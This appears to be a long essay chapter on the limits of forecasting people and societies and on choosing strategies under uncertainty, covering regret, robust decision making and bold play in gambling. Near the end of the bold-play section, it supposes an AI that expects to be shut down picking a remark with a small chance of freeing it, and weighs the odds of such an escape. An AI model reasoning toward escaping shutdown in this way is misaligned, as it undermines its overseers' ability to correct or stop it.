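An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs statistics, such as how often storms of a given size occur, and chaos doesn't prevent him from estimating them. In Lorenz's 1963 model, nobody can predict which wing the system will be on after 100 loops if the measurements are as noisy as Miyoshi and Sun's. But reversing the signs of x and y leaves the equations unchanged, so in the long run the system spends half its time on each wing. Statistics can still mislead if conditions change, as they did when the forces on the Lorenz-96 system changed.

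Holding a system near a chosen state requires less foresight than predicting its path for the same length of time. Miyoshi and Sun's controller could keep the system on one wing for more than 100 loops using forecasts that covered about four. Anyone who knew the controller was working well could also have predicted which wing the system would be on 100 loops later, though not where on that wing. If the controller had stopped measuring and pushing, that prediction would probably have failed within a few loops.

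## How far ahead people and societies can be predicted

Physicists can calculate how fast errors grow on a pinball table because they know the equations for the ball's motion. Nobody has such equations for a person's life, so social scientists gather as much information as they can, make the best forecasts they can from it, and measure the errors. Large errors could mean that the outcome is unpredictable, or only that the forecasters lacked the right data or methods.

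### Six years of a child's life

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the child was 15 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, mostly from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

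The teams could see the outcomes for half the families. Salganik and colleagues then scored the predictions on other families, using

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions ÷ mean squared error of always guessing the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The best submissions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for everyone.

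The best submissions were only somewhat better than a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. This model beat many of the teams. The teams used very different techniques, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, so another technique would probably not have helped much.

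A forecast can have a low R² and still be right most of the time. Only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, so someone who predicts that no family will be evicted will be right about 94% of the time but have an R² slightly below zero. The hard part is identifying the few families that will experience something unusual. Job loss was more common, at 21%, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that such differences make the scores hard to compare.

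Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They chose many of the families because the child's grades were far above or below the best prediction. On a scale from 1 to 4, the algorithm predicted an average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school and worked in the basement that term, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it. A girl they call Bella began to struggle when her father died and her mother became depressed. Both changes came after age nine, so the earlier surveys couldn't have recorded them.

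Better surveys might have helped in other cases. When one girl had to say how close she felt to her mother, the lowest answer was "not very close", which didn't convey that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out. But adding more variables makes it harder to find enough similar families to learn from. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

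The interviews show how predictions can fail, but not how much of the total error came from events like these. Sara McLanahan, who co-wrote the Challenge's results, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

Other outcomes may be easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their abilities and education. The models did about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. These results may not hold for today's pupils. Abilities and education also develop over many years, whereas a job loss can be sudden.

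### What chaos in the brain implies

Chaos may also limit how well anyone can predict a person. In *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson reviewed the evidence and found both chaotic and regular activity at almost every scale, from single nerve cells to societies.

In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and humans. Below nine flashes a second, each flash produced the same response. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, it became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but it becomes regular when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned. This regular activity seems to follow an unstable periodic orbit, like those Ott and colleagues used to control chaotic systems.

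Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings of normal human brain activity show chaos or noise. During an epileptic seizure, the activity is clearly chaotic, and uncertainty about it doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. By the horizon formula, measuring the activity a million times more accurately would extend a detailed forecast by only six to ten seconds.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain, but they also say it is clearly false that human behaviour is unpredictable in every respect. An office worker's nerve cells may never fire in the same pattern twice, yet she catches the 8:10 train on most weekdays. If she oversleeps, she skips breakfast and still catches it, correcting the delay before it can grow, as a controller would.

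Much of the evidence for chaos comes from single cells, animals and seizures, so it is a weak guide to how quickly ordinary behaviour becomes unpredictable. It gives more reason to doubt a forecast of someone's exact words next month than a forecast of where she will be working. We also don't need chaos to explain why the Challenge's predictions failed. Charles's bad term had an ordinary cause that nobody knew about in time.

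### The same songs in eight worlds

When people can see what others choose, a small early difference in popularity can grow. How much this matters for a hit song is hard to tell, because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times.

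On a website now usually called Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero. A song's share of downloads among people who saw no counts served as a measure of its quality.

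The same song could end up at quite different ranks in different worlds. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Seeing the counts also made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

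Salganik, Dodds and Watts argue that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this unpredictability, because the worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable groups of people. They expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews also matter.

An option that leads early by luck doesn't always stay ahead. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option could recover if enough people choose it despite its unpopularity, since each of them gives others a reason to do the same. A forecaster might then find it easier to predict which option eventually wins than which one leads after a week.

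### Which posts will spread

Twitter offers far more data than most markets. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often users would pass on each of 852 million tweets containing links from February 2015. They used only information available before each tweet appeared.

Models that predicted a tweet's success from the content it linked to had an R² well below 0.05, even when they included how earlier tweets with the same link had done. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. The best model reached 0.48, and the average success of the user's past tweets alone did almost as well as all the other variables combined.

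To see how much better a perfect forecaster could do, Martin and colleagues simulated eight billion cascades on an artificial network of seven million users. When every post was equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing, R² was 0.93. When posts typically differed in appeal by only 15%, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew everything except the outcome of chance events. Errors in judging a post's appeal lowered it further.

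The real network is more complicated than the simulated one, and a few enormous cascades can strongly affect R². The result still suggests that, even with more data, the spread of individual tweets would have remained far from certain.

Forecasts improve a great deal once a post has begun to spread. Martin and colleagues excluded such forecasts because they don't help anyone design a successful post. But they can help someone who has published 50 posts and has money to promote one. She can wait a day and promote the post that is doing best, a closed-loop plan that doesn't require her to predict which one it will be.

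### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied political forecasters since the 1980s. His early work covered events one, three or five years ahead. Experts had trouble forecasting events in their own field better than experts from other fields did. They also struggled to beat simple projections based on how often leaders, policies and economic indicators had changed in the past.

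In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) found that forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they reached, but that how quickly accuracy fell depended on the region, the period and the subject. They reject the common summary of the findings above, that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

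Their own study scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters predicted which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Both kinds of change are slow and fairly rare, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

Tetlock and colleagues measured error with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability f, the score is

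(f − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. That is an easy standard to beat when change is rare, so the table also shows how someone would have scored by always giving the true overall rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a change within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
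| Error if always forecasting the overall rate of change | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Experts' average error | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average error | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Error added by each extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Both groups did better than this standard on both subjects. Experts on nuclear weapons clearly outperformed other forecasters, mainly because they were better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Experts on borders did no better than other forecasters. Forecasting 25 years ahead instead of five added about 0.04 to the error on nuclear weapons and about 0.10 on borders.

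In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues say that their results undercut the common view that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists, but the border results fit that view fairly well. The nuclear results depend on few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. If Iran had tested a bomb before 2022, the experts' advantage would have been larger, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They had to answer in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

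Better evidence about such long horizons is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a comment on the 2023 study, says the study is valuable because it assesses forecasts systematically instead of picking out a famous success or failure.

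Tetlock also helped lead the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournament, whose organisers called the most accurate participants "superforecasters". Many AI researchers now compare AI systems against superforecasters' results.

### AI forecasters catch up

In a public forecasting tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some questions are about how published figures, such as economic statistics or share prices, will change. Others come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

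The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A year earlier, the typical member of the public still outperformed every model. In a later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range of January 2026 to November 2027.

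The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also scored better than the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A few months earlier, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that the best AI's error on prediction platform questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039).

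The Institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the different questions that newer systems answer. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines keep improving while the human standard stays the same. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

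*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post with published code, raises a different problem. On platform questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which is itself a good forecast. Of the entrants with enough results to test, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their similar scores may therefore show mainly that neither could improve much on the market price.

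*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that earlier reports of parity could have been due to chance or leakage. Leakage happens when a system finds the answer in its search results. It can't affect ForecastBench in the same way, because the benchmark's questions are about events that haven't happened yet.

AI systems can probably now match very good human forecasters on questions like these. But a system joins the main ranking 50 days after its developers submit it, so its first scores can't measure how well it predicts events years ahead. Superforecasters are also often wrong, so matching them doesn't mean the events are predictable.

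### Averages, habits and incentives

Even when nobody can predict individual cases, their average may be quite predictable. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of Twitter that explained only about a third of the variation in cascade size. But when researchers grouped tweets by the cascade size the model predicted, the average size in each group matched the prediction almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98.

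Suppose someone writes to 1,000 strangers, each with an independent 10% chance of replying. She can be about 97% sure of getting between 80 and 120 replies, although she can't tell who will send them. A plan that needs replies from ten particular people has a one in ten billion chance of working, while a plan that needs a reply from at least one of 50 people has a 99.5% chance.

The averages are this stable only if people decide independently. In Music Lab, adding more listeners to one world wouldn't have cancelled out its early luck, because later listeners could see how often earlier listeners had downloaded each song.

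Survey experiments also measure averages. Researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers. A language model could predict the difference between the groups well and still be poor at predicting any one person's answer.

Habits are easier to predict because the past contains direct evidence of them. That is why the simple model included a child's situation at nine among its four variables, and why a user's past success was the most useful predictor of a tweet's success. Such forecasts fail when something breaks the pattern, as Bella's father's death did.

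Incentives help with prediction because people can respond to them in different ways with the same overall result. If a city doubles its parking charges, some drivers will take the bus, some will share a car and others will park further out. A forecaster can expect fewer cars in the centre without knowing who will do what, but will find it harder to predict how large the effect will be or whether another incentive will outweigh it, as other work did for some of the officials in Oakland.

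Tetlock and colleagues make a similar point about timing. An engineer can't say exactly when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how quickly the risk grows. If the risk is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance of a slide within a century is 63%. A plan therefore has good odds if it needs the house to stand for the next year, but almost none if it needs the house to fall on a particular day.

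### When people learn of the forecast

People can change what they do in response to a forecast, but a storm can't. If traders discover a pattern in share prices, they will buy or sell to profit from it, and the pattern will tend to disappear. This is partly why Heninger and Johnson are sceptical of claims to have found chaos in financial markets.

A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), researchers returned to the artificial music market and reversed the popularity rankings shown to participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall, and a song's popularity became a poorer guide to its appeal.

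Political forecasts can help cause or prevent what they predict. Tetlock and colleagues note that governments that see nuclear deterrence as fragile might speed up their own weapons programmes or support efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In the second case, a warning that too many countries will get nuclear weapons could turn out wrong because governments believed it.

A forecaster can sometimes make an accurate public forecast by allowing for how people will react to it. Suppose 90% of a town would go to a festival if nobody expected a crowd, and each percentage point in the published forecast keeps 0.8% of the town at home. If the forecast is 90%, only 18% will go, but if it is 50%, 50% will go.

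To find that number, the forecaster has to know how people will react on average. The same method won't work on one person who is determined to prove the forecaster wrong. If an engineer hears that someone expects her to open a door at noon, she can leave it shut. The forecaster could keep the prediction secret, but may give it away by acting on it, for example by waiting outside the door just before noon.

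## How to choose a strategy when the probabilities are in doubt

A farmer has to choose a crop in March, when forecasters expect a wet summer. Strategy A is a crop that earns $100,000 if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry. Like a precise causal chain, it pays well only if events go as predicted. Strategy B, the robust choice, is a hardier crop that earns $60,000 whether the summer is wet or dry.

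| | Wet summer, as forecast | Dry summer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Strategy B | 60 | 60 | 40 |

The expected value of a strategy is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If p is the probability of a wet summer, the expected value is 100p for A and 60 for B. A farmer who maximises expected value should therefore plant A only if she thinks a wet summer is more than 60% likely.

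She could also choose without probabilities, by minimizing her largest possible regret. Regret is the gap between what a strategy yields in a given future and what the best strategy for that future would have yielded. B earns 40 less than A in a wet summer, and A earns 60 less than B in a dry one, so she should plant B. If she can divide her land, she can reduce her largest possible regret to 24 by planting 40% of it with A and the rest with B. She then earns 76 in a wet summer or 36 in a dry one.

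Satisficing means looking for a result that is good enough. If the farmer needs 50 to cover her costs, B is good enough in any summer, but A is good enough only in a wet one. If she needs 80, B is never good enough. A satisficer's choice can therefore depend entirely on the threshold she sets.

### When expected utility favours the robust choice

Expected value gives every dollar equal weight, but the first 60 might save the farm and the next 40 might only buy a newer tractor. Economists allow for this by using utility, a number for how much a result matters to the person choosing. If the farmer's utility is the square root of her earnings, 100 has a utility of 10 and 60 has a utility of about 7.7, so A has the higher expected utility only if a wet summer is more than about 77% likely.

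Doubt about the forecast can also favour B. If the farmer thinks these forecasters are equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 20% of the time, she should put the chance of a wet summer at 55%. A is then worth 55 on average, less than B. A is also worth less than B if it needs ten independent conditions that each hold 95% of the time, since all ten hold together only 59.9% of the time. In both cases she reaches the robust choice by ordinary averaging, with no special rule for uncertainty.

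### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner who compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value will tend to have overestimated it. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the estimates are right on average. A plan can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the planner overestimated it, so picking the highest estimate favours overestimated plans as well as good ones.

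Suppose three plans are equally good and the planner's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will be too high by 0.85 on average. With ten such plans the average is 1.54, and with a thousand it is 3.24. Searching through more plans therefore increases the planner's disappointment, unless the search also finds better plans.

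The effect shrinks when one plan is clearly better than the rest, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figure for the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the plans' true values are one standard deviation apart. The planner still picks the best of the three plans 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the planner picks the best one 98% of the time.

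A statistician's blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the highest one is still the best bet, but the ranking can change if some are much less reliable than others.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner already knew about plans of that kind. With bell-shaped errors, the adjusted estimate is

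adjusted estimate = usual value + w × (estimate − usual value)

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Suppose the farmer estimates that A is worth 70. Crops like A have been worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and her errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 20. Then w is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, and her adjusted estimate is 54. She has grown B for years and knows that it earns 60, so she should plant B even though A looked better.

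This is a serious problem for a planner choosing among precise causal chains. The planner can imagine thousands of them, has usually tested none, and will be drawn to the one whose links it has most overrated. Its estimate of a strategy it has used many times needs a much smaller correction.

### What it is worth to keep an option open

Suppose the farmer could put off her choice from March until May, when she would know whether the summer will be wet, but planting late would cost her 10 whichever crop she chose. By waiting, she earns 90 in a wet summer and 50 in a dry one. If a wet summer is 60% likely, she earns 74 on average by waiting, compared with 60 by planting either crop now. Waiting is the best choice whenever the chance of a wet summer is between 25% and 83%. Outside that range, she is sure enough of the weather that the delay costs more than the information is worth.

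Economists call the value of being able to decide later option value. The economist Zhao illustrates it with an investment that costs $84 and will earn either $5 or $15 a year forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, a yearly income is worth ten times its amount, so the average income of $10 a year is worth $100, and investing now gains $16 on average. An investor who checks only whether the expected gain is positive would invest now.

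But if she waits a year, she will learn the true income. If it is $5, the investment is worth only $50 and she can turn it down. If it is $15, she gains $150 − $84, or $66. Half of $66, reduced by a year's interest, is $30, so waiting is worth nearly twice as much as investing now.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, divides the value of waiting into the value of being able to invest later and the value of learning before deciding. In Zhao's example, an investor who waited a year without learning anything could still invest then, which would be worth $16/1.1, or about $14.50. The remaining $15.50 or so of the value of waiting comes from what she learns. Traeger's rule is to invest now only if the expected gain from doing so exceeds the sum of these two values.

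Learning is valuable here because it could change the investor's decision. If the investment cost $40, she would want it even if it returned only $5 a year, and waiting would only delay her $60 gain by a year. The investment also has to be hard to reverse, since an investor who could get her money back would lose little by starting early. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) argues that most business investment is largely irreversible and can be delayed.

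Planners can also overrate flexibility. According to the blog post on the optimizer's curse, someone evaluating a decision tree (a diagram of choices and chance events) will overestimate its value if she assumes she will take the best-looking option at every later branch and averages those estimates. A planner that postpones more decisions may count more of these inflated estimates.

### Robust Decision Making

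So far the farmer has been able to put some number on the chance of a wet summer. Policy makers planning decades ahead may not agree on one, or on how the system they are dealing with works. Lempert and colleagues call this deep uncertainty, and include cases in which people disagree about how good the possible outcomes would be. Their book from 2003 sets out a method for such decisions, Robust Decision Making, which starts from a proposed strategy instead of a forecast:

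1. The people involved agree on their goals, the actions they could take and the uncertain factors outside their control. Analysts connect these in a computer model.
2. The analysts run the model on hundreds or even millions of combinations of assumptions, and record how well the strategy does in each simulated future.
3. They search the results for the conditions that distinguish futures in which the strategy fails from those in which it succeeds.
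4. They revise the strategy to cope with those conditions, compare the alternatives and test again.

A revised strategy often includes signposts, which are measurements to watch, and rules for what to change if a measurement crosses a threshold. In the book's example, on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, Lempert and colleagues found no robust fixed strategy and turned to strategies that could change over time.

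*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, used the method. In 2005 the agency adopted a 25-year plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan didn't account for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 simulated futures with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% higher than expected. It failed in about 120 of the 200.

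The analysts then looked for what these failures had in common. High costs depended on three conditions occurring together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the groundwater fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports by more than expected. If any of the three was absent, the plan generally did fairly well.

| Version of the plan | Futures with high costs, out of 200 |
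|---|---|
| Original plan with a fixed schedule | about 120 |
| Same first steps, with a review every five years | about 30 |
| Reviews, more recycling and more water stored for dry years | 25 |

At each review, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and act if the gap had grown too large. That change alone removed about three quarters of the failures without changing the agency's first steps. The agency chose the version with 25 failures. Other improvements could have removed almost all the remaining failures but would have been harder to carry out.

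The method can also reveal an assumption that determines the result of an ordinary forecast. Before Congress renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2007, two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about those payments.

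These examples show that the method can find weaknesses in a plan, but the water agency's improvement was only in a model. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that nobody has yet been able to observe whether such strategies do better over several decades, so they examine whether the reasoning behind the method is sound.

### Hidden probabilities

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad discuss robust satisficing, which means choosing the strategy that is good enough across the widest range of possibilities. Those possibilities can be futures, as in the water study, or different probability estimates that all fit the evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the estimates to members of a committee.

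Suppose the farmer's committee has five members, who put the chance of a wet summer at 40%, 45%, 80%, 90% and 95%. By their estimates, A is worth 40, 45, 80, 90 and 95, and B is always worth 60. The farmer needs to earn 50. B meets that target by all five estimates and A by only three, so a robust satisficer plants B. But three of the five members think A is the better crop, and the average of all five estimates is 70%, which would make A worth 70.

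The climate ethicist John Broome would advise the farmer to settle on her best guess and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad think robustness is appealing because the strategy chosen this way could be disastrous according to other estimates that the evidence doesn't exclude. They also object to rules based only on the most pessimistic estimate, because one extreme estimate would then outweigh all the moderate ones.

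To avoid that, a robust satisficer has to judge strategies by the share of the committee that accepts them, which means giving each member a weight. In the example, each member's weight is one fifth. If that weight is the member's chance of being right, robust satisficing depends on the kind of probabilities it was supposed to do without, and the farmer is committed to a 70% chance of a wet summer after all. She can hardly claim to know exactly how likely each estimate is to be correct while saying that she has too little evidence for a probability of rain.

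Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that when evidence is vague, the reasonable state of mind may itself be vague, and the whole committee represents it. On this view, there need not be one member who is right and four who are wrong. The farmer can then count how many members accept B without saying that any of them is probably correct, just as counting votes in an election doesn't estimate the chance that a particular voter is right.

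They aren't sure how many people this reply will persuade, and it fits some uses of the method badly. The method's supporters often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply is weaker still when analysts count futures instead of estimates, because exactly one future will happen. Reducing the failures from 120 of the 200 futures to 25 sounds impressive partly because people naturally treat the futures as about equally likely. If the 25 included the most probable futures, the agency would have much less reason to be pleased.

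The water agency could answer that it didn't need exact weights. Adding reviews removed so many failures that the revised plan would probably look better under a wide range of weights. This is a good practical defence of the method, but it still relies on rough probabilities.

### A fixed threshold or the smallest regret

Mogensen and Thorstad also use voting theory to argue that a strategy should be good enough for most of the committee, instead of best for most of it. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone wins. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this problem. Robust satisficing works the same way, so a planner's choice won't depend on how finely it divides its options.

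This argument requires a fixed threshold, but Lempert and colleagues usually measure whether a strategy is good enough by its regret, which depends on the other strategies available. Suppose the farmer can also plant crop C, which earns 130 in a wet summer and loses 50 in a dry one. B's largest regret is now 70, because it earns 70 less than C in a wet summer. A's largest regret is still 60, and C's is 110. A farmer who minimises her largest regret should therefore switch from B to A when C becomes available, even though she won't plant C.

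Lempert and colleagues defend the use of regret on the grounds that decision makers don't want their choices to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern less weight, especially when the aim is to avoid a catastrophe. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every strategy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

They don't claim to have shown that robust satisficing is correct. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but other voting methods, some of which need no threshold, might be better than both.

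### When robustness costs too much

A robust strategy protects against a wrong forecast, but a planner can give up too much for that protection. If the forecasters are right 90% of the time, a farmer who plants B gives up 30 a year on average. Lempert and colleagues accept that planning around a prediction works well when the prediction is accurate and undisputed.

A planner that makes many similar choices also needs less of this insurance. Suppose a company owns 100 farms, each with an independent 70% chance of a wet summer. Planting A everywhere would earn more than planting B everywhere about 98% of the time. Farms in the same valley wouldn't offer this protection, because one dry summer would ruin them all.

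A robust strategy is worthless if it can't meet the goal. If the farmer owes the bank 100 in the autumn and will lose the farm if she can't pay, she is certain to lose it if she plants B. She should plant A even if a wet summer is only 10% likely. This choice still maximizes expected utility, with a utility of 1 for keeping the farm and 0 for losing it.

### Bold play

Mathematicians have studied this situation in casino gambling. Shepp (2009) describes a gambler who owes money to the mafia and will die if he can't repay it. He doesn't care how much he has left if he falls short, so he wants the strategy most likely to get him the full amount.

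Suppose he has $50, needs $100 and can bet on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. A winning bet pays the amount of the stake. The formulas in Siegrist, *How to Gamble If You Must*, give these odds if he always bets the same amount until he reaches $100 or has nothing left:

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching $100 |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5% |
| $5 | 26% |
| $10 | 37% |
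| $25 | 45% |
| $50 | 47% |

On average, the casino keeps 2/38 of every dollar he bets. Since he ends with either $100 or nothing,

chance of success = ($50 − 2/38 × average total amount bet) ÷ $100

On average, a gambler who starts with $50 and makes one-dollar bets plays about 940 spins before he reaches his target or goes broke, and he loses almost all of the $50 to the casino's share. A single bet of $50 costs him only $2.63 on average. In an unfavourable game, he should therefore bet as little as possible in total on the way to either outcome.

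In 1965 Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when the odds are against a gambler who wants to reach $100, no strategy gives him a better chance than bold play. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains that under bold play the gambler always bets everything he has, or exactly what he needs to reach the target if that is less. With $75 he would bet $25, and if he lost he could still bet the remaining $50, which gives him a 72% chance overall. With $12.50 he has to win three times in a row, and his chance is about 11%. The plan that starts from $12.50 is a precise causal chain with no fallback, but no other plan is more likely to work.

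The advice reverses when the game favours the gambler. If 20 of the 38 pockets were red, one-dollar bets would turn his $50 into $100 in 99.5% of attempts, compared with 53% for a single $50 bet. Siegrist proves that the smallest allowed bets are best in such games. A planner should therefore act many times when it has a small advantage and as few times as possible when it has a small disadvantage.

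The gambler may not know which of these games he is playing. If he thinks the two wheels are equally likely, one-dollar bets and a single bet both give him a 50% chance. He can raise this to about 59% by starting with one-dollar bets and switching to bold play if he falls to $25, by which point he should be 93% sure that the odds are against him. Even a desperate planner can benefit from testing its situation, if the tests don't use up too much of what it has left.

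Whether bold play is best also depends on the rules of the casino. Schweinsberg showed that betting as much as possible isn't always best when each bet is capped, because a slightly smaller bet can leave enough money to recover from a loss. Dubins showed that bold play isn't always best either when the chance of winning changes with the gambler's fortune. A planner whose odds improve as it gathers resources may therefore have reason to be cautious even while the odds are against it.

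Time pressure can make bold play better. On the favourable wheel, a gambler with $50 who has time for only one spin has to bet all of it, because smaller bets can't reach $100. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) proves that bold play remains the best strategy when the number of bets is limited, as long as each bet has at most an even chance of winning and pays no more than the stake. A target that rises with inflation, as in Chen (2012), similarly gives the gambler a reason to reach it quickly. Bold play is still the best strategy there for bets on red in an unfavourable game.

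An ice hockey coach whose team is a goal behind in the last minute may replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes the other team more likely to score, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. A company close to bankruptcy may likewise put its remaining money into one product, especially if its owners lose no more when its debts grow.

A planner can therefore have good reason to risk everything on a narrow plan if falling short is as bad as losing everything, and if waiting or taking small steps would lower its chances. But it should still choose the plan most likely to work, and unnecessary steps make a plan less likely to work. An AI that expected to be shut down after one more remark might choose a remark with a tiny chance of freeing it. If a direct request had better odds, the AI would have no reason to choose a remark that relied on a long series of conversations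 between strangers.

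## What military doctrine says about friction and planning

Military doctrine is the written guidance an armed force gives its members on how to plan and fight. Much of it concerns how to act when events don't go as expected. Officers plan with poor information against an enemy who responds to how their army fights, and their plans depend on thousands of people who may be tired or frightened.

Many writers of military doctrine start from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, published in 1832 after his death, he wrote that everything in war is very simple, "but the simplest thing is difficult". He attributed this to friction, his word for the many small difficulties that separate war in practice from war on paper.

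His first example is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of the day's journey before night, with fresh horses on a good road. At the next station he finds no horses, or bad ones. He then meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and is glad to reach any lodging at all. No single obstacle stops him, but together they leave him far short of what he expected. The approvals in Oakland went wrong in much the same way, through delays more often than refusals.

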